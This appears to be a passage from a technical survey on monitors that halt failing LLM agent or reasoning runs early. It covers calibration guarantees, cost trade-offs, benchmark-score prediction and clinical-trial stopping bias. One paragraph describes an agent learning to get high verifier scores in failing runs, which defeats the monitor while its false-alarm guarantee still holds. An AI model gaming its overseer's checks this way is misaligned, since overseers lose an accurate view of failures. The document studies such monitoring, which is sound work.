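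Repeated checks cause a separate problem. In the example with high and low readings, a low reading considered alone means a 20% chance of success, and a high one means 80%. A verifier that reported these numbers would be perfectly calibrated at every step. Yet a monitor that halted each run at its first low reading would break the 25% limit, because over ten steps

$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 89\%$$

of successful runs have at least one low reading. The limit requires a probability that takes all the earlier readings into account. After four high readings and one low one, the chance of success is 98%, not 20%.

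Treating the readings as independent when they aren't also causes errors. If the verifier simply repeated its first reading at every step, three low readings would be no more informative than one. The correct ratio would stay at 4, but multiplying the three ratios would give 64. With a threshold of 20, the monitor would then halt 20% of successful runs instead of at most 5%.

### How E-valuator sets its threshold

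Sadhuka and colleagues' method, E-valuator, learns the likelihood ratio from data and then corrects for its own estimation errors:

1. The developer collects finished runs with known outcomes and the verifier's score after each action, then splits the runs randomly into two halves.
2. On one half, the developer trains a separate classifier for each step. It predicts success from all the scores up to that step, and Bayes' rule turns the prediction into a likelihood ratio.
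3. In the other half, the developer keeps only the successful runs and records the highest ratio that each one reached.
4. The developer sorts these maximums and uses one of them as the threshold. The monitor halts any new run whose ratio exceeds it.

Using the maximums solves the problem of repeated checks. A run triggers an alarm at some point only if its maximum exceeds the threshold, so each successful run counts once, however many steps it has.

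If the true distribution of maximums were known, a 9% false alarm rate would require a threshold that 9% of them exceed. A finite sample may put this threshold too low, so the method chooses a higher one. With $n$ successful runs, it uses the $k$-th smallest maximum, where $k$ is the smallest number that satisfies

$$P(\text{Binomial}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge k) \le \delta.$$

The false alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration runs. Its average over possible calibration sets is at most $\alpha + \delta$.

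For a total limit of 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.09 and $\delta$ to 0.01. The safest available threshold is the highest maximum in the sample. The chance that all $n$ maximums fall below the correct threshold is $0.91^n$, which drops below 1% only when $n$ is at least 49. With fewer than 49 successful runs, the method sets an infinite threshold and never halts a run.

This protection makes the monitor conservative. With 200 successful runs, only eight of their maximums (4%) lie above the threshold, although the method allows 9%. With 1,000 successful runs, about 7% do. Stricter limits also require much more data. A total limit of 1%, divided in the same proportions, requires at least 765 successful runs. An agent that succeeds on a tenth of its tasks would need about 7,650 runs to produce that many successes, and the classifiers need separate runs.

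The guarantee comes entirely from the last two steps, so it would hold for any score, even a useless one. The likelihood ratio matters for power, because if the probabilities are exact, no other e-process has a higher average logarithm in failing runs.

### What the method caught and what it cost

Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents on six datasets, three for mathematics and three for question answering. The verifiers were Claude Haiku 3.5, which output a probability of success after each tool call, and a process reward model. They scored a random successful run above a random failed one only 59% to 70% of the time. The researchers used 20% of each dataset for calibration and repeated the test with 50 random splits.

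E-valuator stayed within its false alarm limit on every dataset. The table shows the results with a 40% limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Monitor | Failing runs caught (%) | Successful runs halted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, halting below 0.4 | 84 | 60 |
| Estimated likelihood ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 84 | 41 |
| E-valuator | 78 | 31 |
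| Raw scores, threshold from successful runs | 36 | 12 |

The second monitor used a slightly more aggressive form of Ville's inequality that lowers the threshold at the last step. It exceeded the limit by one point here and also exceeded it on three other datasets. Ville's inequality applies to exact likelihood ratios, but the estimated ratios contain errors, so E-valuator measures its threshold on finished runs.

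The last monitor used the same thresholding method as E-valuator but caught less than half as many failures, partly because its false alarm rate was only 12% when up to 40% was allowed. The rate was probably this low because language models tend to output round probabilities, so many runs share the same lowest score and a threshold can't separate them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the likelihood ratio helps at equal false alarm rates.

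A limit of 40% is also very loose. Even E-valuator halted nearly a third of the runs that would have answered correctly.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the agent solved 57% of the problems without a monitor. With E-valuator, it solved 49% and used 84% of the tokens. Monitoring thus saved 16% of the tokens but lost 14% of the correct answers. A developer who skipped a random 16% of the problems would save about as many tokens and still solve 48%, so at this setting the monitor was barely better than skipping problems at random. It did better on another dataset, keeping up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

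On MATH, the other monitors halted runs so late that they needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy. With a 30% limit, E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to detect a failing run, compared with at least 6.8 for the other monitors. Many of E-valuator's alarms came after the agent's first action.

### Which runs the guarantee covers

The limit applies to all successful runs like those in the calibration set taken together, not to each kind of task separately. Suppose 90% of successes are on easy tasks, where the monitor halts 2% of those successes, and 10% are on hard tasks, where it halts 80% of the successes. The overall false alarm rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80% = 9.8%, which is within a limit of 10%. But a developer who cares most about the hard tasks would lose four out of five successes there. This pattern is plausible because successful attempts at hard problems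 often include the detours and errors typical of failed ones.

If easier tasks raise the success rate but successful runs produce the same scores as before, the false alarm rate doesn't change, because it depends only on successful runs. But the same change can make predicted probabilities inaccurate. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the relationship between confidence and actual success changes with the overall success rate. For example, a score that means a 20% chance of success when half of all runs succeed means a 50% chance when 80% do.

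A new version of the agent usually changes the scores of successful runs as well, and the old threshold's guarantee then no longer holds. Sadhuka and colleagues didn't test this, since their calibration and test runs came from random splits of the same data. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) gives some evidence from models that control robots. The researchers calibrated a failure detector with false alarm limits between 10% and 50%. Every detector that the method certified stayed within its limit on familiar tasks, but between 40% and 86% did on new tasks, depending on the limit. These shares are rough, because the experiment had only 14 repetitions.

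Training an agent to get high scores from the verifier can defeat the monitor without breaking the guarantee. In the example with high and low readings, suppose the agent learns to get high readings as often in failing runs as in successful ones. The false alarm rate is still 1.5%, so a developer who tracked only false alarms wouldn't notice that the monitor now catches only 1.5% of failures.

### Limits on the average error of a stopping rule

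Related methods stop reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models often reach an answer early and then keep checking it, so many of the methods stop them when the answer seems ready, not when the run seems hopeless. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) set their thresholds using solved problems. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) needs no such data. All three limit errors, but they test different hypotheses.

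| Method | Hypothesis it tries to reject | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadhuka and colleagues | This run will succeed | The share of would-be successes halted |
| Wu and colleagues | Stopping at this threshold has an average risk above the limit | In the main version, early answers that differ from the final one |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, with a different measure of risk | Wrong early answers, or lost correct ones, averaged over all problems |
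| Lee and colleagues | The signal in this run shows no trend toward stopping | The chance of stopping when there is no such trend |

Wu and colleagues use a procedure called *learn then test*, which tests thresholds instead of runs. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10% and a threshold leads to four errors on 100 calibration problems. If its true error rate were 10% or more, the chance of four or fewer errors would be at most 2.4%, so the developer can accept the threshold at the 5% level. With five errors, the chance would be as high as 5.8%, so the developer could not accept it. The procedure tests the most cautious threshold first, then thresholds that stop earlier and earlier, until one fails. This order keeps the chance of accepting a threshold that violates the limit within 5%, provided the error rate only rises as stopping gets earlier.

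The method's main version compares the early answer with the one the model would give after its full reasoning. This needs no answer key and works for problems the model can't solve. But stopping at a wrong answer counts as harmless if the model would have given the same wrong answer later. The method cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% on problems like those used for calibration and by up to 20% on other datasets.

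An average limit also allows large differences between problems. In *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026), which uses the same procedure, error rates on new problems stayed close to their targets. With a 10% target, however, the procedure saved almost no tokens on many problems and stopped almost immediately on many others.

Conformal Thinking, Wang and colleagues' method, stops and returns an answer when the model's confidence is high enough, and gives up when confidence fails to rise on schedule. Giving up is closer to halting a failing run. The loss for giving up on a problem is the share of remaining checkpoints at which the model's answer would have been correct. The method averages this loss over all problems, including those the model can't solve, so its measure of risk differs from the false alarm rate.

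Suppose a model would eventually solve 20 of 100 problems, and its answer to each of those 20 would be right at half of the remaining checkpoints. Halting all 20 runs gives a risk of 20 × 0.5/100 = 0.10, so a rule with a 10% risk limit could halt every run that would have succeeded. A developer who wants to protect successes should therefore measure how often the rule halts runs that would have succeeded, as a fraction of all such runs, as E-valuator does.

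Wang and colleagues add a safety margin to the measured risk to allow for a small sample. They calibrated a model on 50 competition problems and repeated this with 40 random splits. The risk on new problems stayed below the target with the margin, but exceeded it in many splits without the margin. Thresholds set on mathematics problems also kept the risk within the target on science questions. The method worked less well when it was calibrated on short reasoning and tested on long reasoning, particularly for the rule about giving up.

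### Stopping without calibration data

Lee and colleagues object that developers often lack suitable calibration data, and that small samples can't support strict limits. They describe Conformal Thinking's safety margin as a Hoeffding margin, whose standard form is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With $n = 50$ problems and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is 0.17, so even a rule with no errors on those problems couldn't meet a 10% limit.

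Their own method, CES, bets on a signal within each run. After each chunk of reasoning, it makes the model state an answer and counts how many times in a row the answer has stayed the same. One gambler bets that this stability will be above its recent average, and the other bets that it will fall. If $\phi_t$, a number between −1 and 1, is the result of a bet and $\lambda_t$ is the fraction of wealth at stake, the gambler's wealth becomes

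$$E_t = E_{t-1}(1 + \lambda_t \phi_t).$$

The stake depends only on earlier results and never exceeds half the gambler's wealth. The model gives its current answer when the first gambler's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, and gives up when the second gambler's does. With $\alpha = 0.1$, six falls in a row at the maximum stake would be enough to reach the threshold of 10, since $1.5^6$ is about 11.4.

Ville's inequality limits the chance of stopping to $\alpha$ for each gambler whose bets don't win on average. The first gambler meets this condition if stability has no tendency to exceed its recent average. But stability also rises when a model repeats a wrong answer that it would later correct. The bets then win, so the limit doesn't apply, even though stopping would be a mistake.

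Lee and colleagues tested three models on four sets of math problems and measured how often CES stopped a run at a wrong answer when the full reasoning would have led to the right one. This happened in 36% of the runs that would have ended correctly with $\alpha = 0.1$, and in 19% with $\alpha = 0.01$.

They also prove a weaker bound of $\alpha c$ when the first gambler tends to win, where $c$ is at least the average final wealth. Their estimates of $c$ range from 158 to 1,118. Even with $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is at least 1.58, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

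CES still worked well for saving tokens. With at most 40% of the usual tokens, it solved 51.7% of the problems, compared with 48.5% for the best version of Conformal Thinking, which never gave up on a problem. Full reasoning solved 72.6%. A developer can lower $\alpha$ to make CES more cautious, but can't treat $\alpha$ as an error rate. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step when an application needs a strict limit on wrong answers.

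## Choosing when to halt a run

E-valuator and similar methods keep false alarms within a limit that the developer has to choose. In *BAGEN*'s tests, halting a run when the agent itself predicted failure saved at least 28% of the tokens in failed runs with every model, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the tokens cost and how valuable a success is.

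### Weighing the remaining cost

Let $V$ be the value of a prefix (here, its chance of success), $W$ the worth of a success, and $c$ the expected cost of finishing the run. Finishing brings in $VW$ on average and costs $c$, so it pays when

$$VW > c, \quad \text{or} \quad V > \frac{c}{W}.$$

If a success is worth 10 and finishing the run would take compute worth 2, the threshold is a 20% chance of success. The tokens already used don't count, because halting can't recover them. The threshold therefore falls as a run nears its end. When the remaining compute is worth 0.5, a 5% chance of success is enough to continue, so a monitor with one fixed threshold will halt too many runs late or too few early.

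Halting may also have a benefit, such as letting a person take over the task. If that benefit is worth $F$, the threshold becomes $(c+F)/W$. With $F = 1$, it rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

This rule compares halting now with running to the end, but a monitor can also wait and halt later. Suppose the value is 0.18 and the remaining cost is 2. Finishing the run would lose 0.2 on average, so the simple rule halts it. But suppose the agent is about to test its program, at a cost of 0.5. One time in three the tests go well and the value rises to 0.54, and otherwise it drops to zero. After a bad result, the monitor can halt the run and save the other 1.5. The expected cost of continuing is then

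$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.5 = 1,$$

not 2. The chance of success is still 0.18, since the monitor halts only runs that would have failed. Continuing now gains 0.8 on average, and the threshold for a prefix in this position falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

For longer runs, a developer can calculate the best rule backward from the last step. If $k$ is the cost of the next step, the worth of being at a prefix is

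$$U(\text{prefix}) = \max\{0,\; E[U(\text{next prefix})] - k\},$$

and at the end $U$ is $W$ for a success and 0 for a failure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) solves an equation of this kind for an agent that can pass its task to a stronger helper, and compares the chance to wait with a stock option. Waiting doesn't raise the average chance of success, just as holding an option doesn't raise the average price of the stock. It has value because the holder can act differently on good and bad news. If the monitor will learn nothing more before the run ends, the option is worthless and the threshold stays at 0.2.

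Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study a version in which generating tokens carries no penalty but halting earns a fixed reward. Their rule halts a response when its value falls below that reward. They prove that with accurate values the rule never does worse than letting every response finish, but it can do worse than a rule that checks later. If the reward is 0.2, halting the run in the example earns 0.2, while waiting for the test results earns $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.54 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.2 = 0.31$. They call the difference the expected recovery surplus, and show that their rule does worse than a single later check by at most this amount.

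They also prove that the rule is the best possible, but only for a model that no other model could outperform. Such a model would answer correctly whenever a correct answer exists, so this result doesn't apply to real models.

In the experiments, a small network trained on final labels copied to every token estimated the values from the language model's internal activations. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the rule halted 90% of its responses, 64% of the rest were correct, compared with 34% for the best baseline. But because only a tenth of the responses were completed, that is 6.4 correct answers per 100 problems, down from 16. Halting so many responses is worthwhile only if each halt is worth more than about 0.11 of a correct answer.

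### Paying for the monitor

Monitoring has a cost too, and it can exceed the savings. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, measure the total cost per solved task. Let $g$ be the share of the agent's costs that halting avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and $r$ the false alarm rate. Then

$$\frac{\text{cost per solve with the monitor}}{\text{cost per solve without it}} = \frac{1-g+m}{1-r},$$

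which is below 1 only when $g > m + r$.

When Claude Opus 5 monitored another Claude model on SWE-bench Verified, it ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study, but using it raised the cost per solve by 34.7%. Its halts avoided 16.0% of the agent's costs and lost 4.3% of the successes, while its own fees equaled 44.9% of the agent's costs.

Liang and colleagues' monitor, StopLoss, is a group of five small language models, each trained on excerpts from finished runs, with every excerpt labeled with the outcome of its run. It checks the agent's last three actions and observations at step 5 and every three steps after that. On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, StopLoss cut the cost per solve by 4.5%. It halted 5.0% of the runs that would have failed and 1.0% of those that would have succeeded.

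On SWE-bench Pro, a costlier benchmark, the same threshold halted 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded, although Liang and colleagues had set it with a target of 5%. They suggest this may be partly because longer runs give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. The cost per solve still fell by 24.2%.

A monitor can lower the cost per solve and still not be worth using, because the lost successes may be worth more than the money saved. If the unmonitored runs cost $C$ in total and produce $S$ successes, the monitor saves $(g-m)C$ and loses $rS$ successes, worth $W$ each. The condition $g > m + r$ applies when a success is worth exactly its average cost, $C/S$. In the SWE-bench Pro test, total spending fell by 45% and successes fell by 28%, so the monitor was worth using only if a success was worth less than about 1.6 times its average cost without the monitor. Someone who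 pays one dollar in tokens for a bug fix worth 50 dollars would be better off without the monitor.

### Dropping the weakest of several candidates

To halt a single run, a monitor needs an accurate probability of success to compare with the threshold. When a program writes several responses to the same prompt and keeps the most promising, it only needs their scores to be in the right order. A scorer that halved every probability would halt far too many single runs, but it would drop the same candidates as an accurate scorer. Bradley-Terry scores also work for choosing among candidates, because they compare prefixes with each other, though they don't show how good any of them is.

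Ranking candidates isn't enough to decide when to give up, however. A rule that drops the worse half will discard a candidate with an 80% chance of success when the others have 90%, and keep one with a 1% chance when the others have less.

Ranking by expected reward can also be wrong when the goal is a single excellent response. Suppose a finished response has scored 6, and we can continue only one of two unfinished candidates. The first always ends with a 5. The second ends with a 9 a fifth of the time and a 2 otherwise, for an average of 3.4. The ranking favors the first, but only the second can improve on the 6. If each response either succeeds or fails, and the endings are independent, ranking by expected reward works, because keeping the candidates with the highest values gives the best chance that at least one succeeds.

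*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) was an early application to language models. Best-of-N writes $N$ complete responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It works well, but it spends most of its computation on responses it discards. Speculative Rejection begins with as many responses as the processor can handle. When memory is about to run out, it scores the unfinished responses, drops a fixed share of them, starting with the lowest-scoring, and continues with the rest. Because the cutoff depends on the current scores, it adjusts to prompts on which all responses score high or low.

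Sun and colleagues illustrate the potential savings with 1,000 responses to a request for help with hacking a bank account. The response that eventually scored highest had scored 2.92 after 256 tokens. Dropping every response below 2.92 at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without changing the answer returned. But a developer could know that cutoff only after every response was finished. Speculative Rejection instead drops a preset share of the responses, and may lose the best one.

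On one processor, Speculative Rejection reached reward scores that Best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match. Part of this advantage may come from the software, since Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient program for their own method but used a standard library function for Best-of-N. GPT-4-Turbo compared the chosen responses with those from Best-of-120. Speculative Rejection won 66.2% of these comparisons on average, and Best-of-3,840 won 62.9%. With the Mistral model, however, Best-of-3,840 won more often, 76.1% to 69.4%. The gain was smallest for a model that wrote short answers, which left less time to reject any.

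### When deeper search does worse

A search guided by a process reward model, like the one that Cheshmi and colleagues modified, can discard a good solution at any step. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that such searches did no better than Best-of-N despite using more computation. The process reward model estimated the chance of success poorly, and its scores became less reliable at greater depth.

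*Reasoning Is Not a Race* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in models that write long chains of reasoning. The expected quality of the steps either rose to a peak and then declined, or declined from the start, so continuing the guided search could make the solution worse. The paper's remedy, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, halts the search when it detects the peak. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a reward is above or below the average of nearby rewards. If those rewards average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a reward of 0.70 has a z-score of −2. Adding the same amount to every reward would leave the z-scores unchanged, so the method can work with a scorer that overrates everything equally. On several math benchmarks, the method did better than both ordinary guided search and methods without a process reward model.

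In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) trace the problem to extreme values. A search keeps whatever scores highest, including bad prefixes that the scorer overrates. They prove that such errors become more likely as the search goes deeper. Their method chooses prefixes that would still look good if the scores were somewhat wrong. It improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average without retraining.

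### EarlyEval: predicting benchmark scores

When a run is meant to measure an agent, it can be halted early without losing a success. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops benchmark runs early and records the predicted outcome as the score. If the prediction is correct, the score is the same as it would have been for the full run, so the method can stop both runs that are going well and runs that are failing. The savings matter because one pass through SWE-bench Verified with a leading model costs $715 to $935, and developers repeat the test many times.

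In one example, an agent took 45 steps to fix a bug in a function that handles file paths. It made its only change to the source code at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing. An observer who knew the correct fix could have recorded a success halfway through.

EarlyEval learns to make such predictions from other agents' finished runs on the same benchmark:

1. It cuts each run after every step, and every prefix inherits the final outcome. Long runs yield more prefixes, so each prefix gets a smaller weight and every run counts equally.
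2. It describes each prefix by the agent's behavior (such as repeated actions and error messages), the text so far and, where available, the overlap with a reference solution.
3. It trains two sets of decision trees on these descriptions, one to predict success and the other to predict failure, and adjusts their outputs to match the outcomes of held-back runs.
4. It applies both classifiers to a new run at every step and halts as soon as either one is confident enough.

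Shi and colleagues use two classifiers because different behaviors signal success and failure. With perfect forecasts, the two probabilities would always add up to 1, and a single classifier with a high and a low cutoff would make the same decisions.

To simulate a new agent, the researchers held out each agent in turn and trained only on the others. The 16 agents tested on SWE-bench Verified were different language models using the same *scaffold*, the program that gives a model its instructions and carries out its actions. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, EarlyEval halted 34.8% of the runs, and 95.0% of its predictions for those runs were correct. This saved 26.0% of all steps and changed an agent's resolve rate, the share of tasks it solves, by an average of 1.1 percentage points. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.991 with the full leaderboard, and 13 of the 16 agents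 kept their exact positions.

The two kinds of error partly cancelled out. Out of every 100 runs, the success classifier halted about 20 and misclassified about 1.2 of them, while the failure classifier halted about 14 and misclassified about 0.5. The resolve rate was therefore 0.8 points too high on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 saved 63.4% of the steps, but the average absolute change in resolve rate grew to 4.1 points.

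The other two benchmarks were TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and Toolathlon, which tests the use of many software tools. TerminalBench combines several models with several scaffolds, so the researchers did that evaluation twice, once removing all runs that used the tested agent's model and once removing all runs that used its scaffold.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved (%) | Input tokens saved (%) | Mean change in resolve rate (points) | Rank correlation |
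|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0 | 32.7 | 1.1 | 0.991 |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.90 | 25.4 | 42.7 | 2.1 | 0.959 |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 0.85 | 17.7 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 0.994 |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23.0 | 44.1 | 0.9 | 0.994 |

For each benchmark, Shi and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept the change in resolve rate to about 2 points. They chose it using the same results they report, so a developer who sets the threshold in advance may see larger changes.

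The success classifier was much less reliable outside SWE-bench Verified. If its outputs were true probabilities, at least 85% of its predictions at a threshold of 0.85 would be right. On TerminalBench, 82% were right when the model was new and only 69% when the scaffold was new. On Toolathlon, its output never reached the chosen threshold, so it halted no runs. The rank correlations for these two benchmarks therefore come from the failure classifier alone.

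Only SWE-bench Verified supplied reference solutions, and EarlyEval did almost as well without them, saving 24.7% of the steps instead of 26.0%, with an accuracy of 93.9% instead of 95.0%. Removing the information about the agent's behavior reduced the savings to 16.4%. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for comparing versions during development but advise complete runs for published scores.

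### Hard tasks and failing runs

A classifier can predict many outcomes just by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that rates every run by its task's failure rate ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success 90% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUC of 0.90). Yet it can't distinguish the one failed attempt at the easier task from the nine successes.

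EarlyEval's features were tested on 67,074 runs in which a single model attempted many tasks repeatedly. Before the agent had done anything, the AUC across all runs was as high as 0.72, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. Among runs of the same task, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step and stayed below 0.58 through the end of the run.

A correct forecast should take the task's difficulty into account, so the cost rule still applies. But if the forecast depends only on difficulty, the developer could decide against the run before it starts and save every step. A hard task is also no reason to restart, since the next attempt will face the same task. Restarting is worthwhile only if a fresh attempt has better prospects than the current run after subtracting the remaining cost of each. Suppose a success is worth 10. A fresh attempt would succeed 40% of the time and cost 3, while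 the current run has a 30% chance of success and would cost 1 more to finish. Restarting gains 1 on average and continuing gains 2, so the agent should continue.

Relying on task difficulty can also distort benchmark scores, because an unusually good agent solves tasks that earlier agents failed. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval lowered the scores of the three best agents by 0.2 to 1.4 points, while the average agent gained 0.8 points. Random errors would produce a similar pattern, since strong agents have more successes that can be misjudged as failures. These figures therefore don't show how much of the effect comes from difficulty.

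Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to see how many tasks an agent could solve on a fixed token budget. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token worked well, and adding a monitor that could halt runs after five turns didn't help. With simulated monitors, halting helped only when the monitor's AUC within tasks reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors they tested early in runs reached 0.50 to 0.55.

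Ruan and colleagues report that a model's internal activations predict failure from the first round of interaction, but other results cast doubt on such early warnings. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar detectors on two other models and found an average AUC within tasks of 0.51, close to chance. The models and tasks differed, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but the early signal may have come from task difficulty. Later warnings have more support. In one set of runs, the AUC within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang and colleagues train a monitor by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, and it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps.

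### The dispute over early classification

Researchers who work with sensor data have argued about similar problems in early classification, which tries to label a *time series* (a sequence of measurements, such as a heart trace) before it is complete. In *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) doubted that any published method would work in practice.

One of their objections is that a prefix may belong to a longer, harmless pattern. A system that detects the words "cat" and "dog" will raise false alarms at "catalog" and "dogmatic". Withdrawing the alarm later doesn't solve this, because an early alarm is meant to prompt immediate action. The target may also appear inside other patterns, and unrelated events may produce the same sensor readings.

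Wu and colleagues' example of a chemical plant gives the same threshold as the cost rule. An accident costs 1,000 dollars and each alarm prompts a 200-dollar precaution, so alarms are worth their cost only if at least one in five is right. The paper allows five false alarms for each true one, which would lose 200 dollars per true alarm. When Wu and colleagues hid the target gestures in long stretches of random data, one published method raised thousands of false alarms for every true one.

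They also found that many tests leak future data. In standard datasets, each recording has been shifted and rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is impossible for an unfinished recording, because the calculation needs measurements that haven't been taken yet. To see how much this mattered, they shifted each test recording of a hand gesture up or down by a small random amount, comparable to tilting the camera by about two degrees. The accuracy of six algorithms fell from 86.7–95.3% to 58.7–71.3%. The most accurate algorithm dropped furthest, from 95.3% to 58.7%.

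Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021) reply in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* that a system trained on ambiguous beginnings learns to wait. If its training data contain both "cat" and "catalog", it won't act on the first syllable alone. They think the aim is to minimize the combined penalty for mistakes and delay, so a system should wait whenever the penalty for delay is small. They accept that rescaling leaks information to some methods and recommend dropping the affected datasets, but point out that many methods don't need rescaling.

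For agents, this reply mostly answers the objection about prefixes. Each run has a clear beginning, end and outcome, so a monitor doesn't have to find rare events in an endless stream. A monitor trained on labels that prefixes inherit from their finished runs gives an ambiguous prefix an intermediate value. Delay also has a definite downside, which is that the agent runs one more step.

The objection applies again when the new runs differ from the training data. One agent may produce a series of failing tests because it is stuck, while another writes failing tests on purpose before it fixes the code. A monitor trained only on the first agent's runs would halt the second too often. EarlyEval's weaker predictions for unfamiliar scaffolds show that such differences matter in practice.

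A similar leak occurs when studies test a monitor after a fixed percentage of each run, as some do, because nobody knows what percentage of a live run is complete. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor and found an AUC of 0.63 when it read the first 25% of each run, but 0.57 when it read a similar number of turns fixed in advance. The run's final length alone gave 0.61. Much of the predictor's apparent skill therefore came from information that a live monitor wouldn't have.

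## Bias that early stopping leaves in the data

A stopping rule can keep the rate of wrong decisions within its limit and still bias averages later computed from the data. Clinical trials that stop early for benefit are the best-studied case.

Suppose a drug works exactly as well as its developers assumed when they planned a trial with 90% power. The Z-score then averages 3.24 at the end of the trial and 3.24 × √0.5 = 2.29 halfway through. With an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function, the trial stops halfway only if Z exceeds 2.963. The estimated benefit in trials that stop there is therefore at least 2.963/2.29 = 1.29 times the true benefit, and 1.55 times on average. The committee is right that the drug works, but it overestimates the benefit because it stops the trial halfway only when the results so far are unusually high.

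About a quarter of such trials stop halfway. In the rest, the measured benefit averages 0.91 times the true benefit, because the trials with the luckiest first halves have already stopped.

### How large the overestimate is

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 published trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering the same 63 questions. Reviewers who couldn't see the results judged which trials matched. For each question, the paper divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others. A relative risk of 0.8 means that treated patients had 20% fewer bad outcomes. The average ratio was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped ones would typically show 43%, since 0.8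 × 0.71 = 0.57.

The gap depended mostly on how many outcome events, such as deaths, the stopped trial had recorded. The ratio was 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. Once the researchers accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference.

Critics objected that this comparison exaggerates the problem, because a trial's result determines which group it joins. In the drug example, comparing the two groups gives 1.55/0.91 = 1.70, although the stopped trials' results are only 55% too high. When Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all the trials together, the ratio was 0.85 instead of 0.71. But only 55 of the 424 completed trials reported a planned stopping rule. Most of the others probably had no such rule, so sorting trials by result should not have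 made their results too low.

Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, found that leaving out the stopped trials makes a treatment look worse than it is, while pooling all the trials gives an unbiased estimate. The drug example shows why. A trial that stops halfway has half the patients and so gets half the weight:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.5 \times 1.55 + 0.75 \times 0.91}{0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75} = 1.00.$$

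So early stopping adds little bias when a reviewer pools every trial, but a doctor who reads only the stopped trial will overestimate how well the drug works.

Some of the exaggeration would occur even without early stopping, because people pay most attention to trials with significant results. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, separated the two effects by simulating a million trials in which they knew the true benefit. Among typical trials that stopped early, the median overestimate was 14.9 percentage points of risk reduction. It was 5.3 points in trials that ran to their planned end and had significant results, and 2.3 points in large trials that stopped early. Making the threshold stricter, by raising the required Z-score from 2 to 3, reduced the overestimate only from 15.7 to 14.5 points.

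### Corrections and their limits

*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) reviews many ways to correct these estimates. Some methods calculate how much bias the stopping rule causes and subtract it, while others shrink the estimate toward a more plausible value. Other methods produce a *median-unbiased* estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low, or a *mean-unbiased* estimate, which equals the true effect on average but tends to vary more from trial to trial than an uncorrected one.

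A method that is unbiased across all trials can still mislead the reader of a stopped trial. Suppose the estimate uses only the data from the first half of each trial. Since every trial reaches that point, the estimates average exactly 1.00 times the true benefit. But the estimates from trials that stop still average 1.55 times the true benefit, and those from trials that continue now average 0.81 times. The standard mean-unbiased estimate is more precise but has the same averages in these two groups. Robertson and colleagues use the term *conditional bias* for bias among trials that ended in a particular way.

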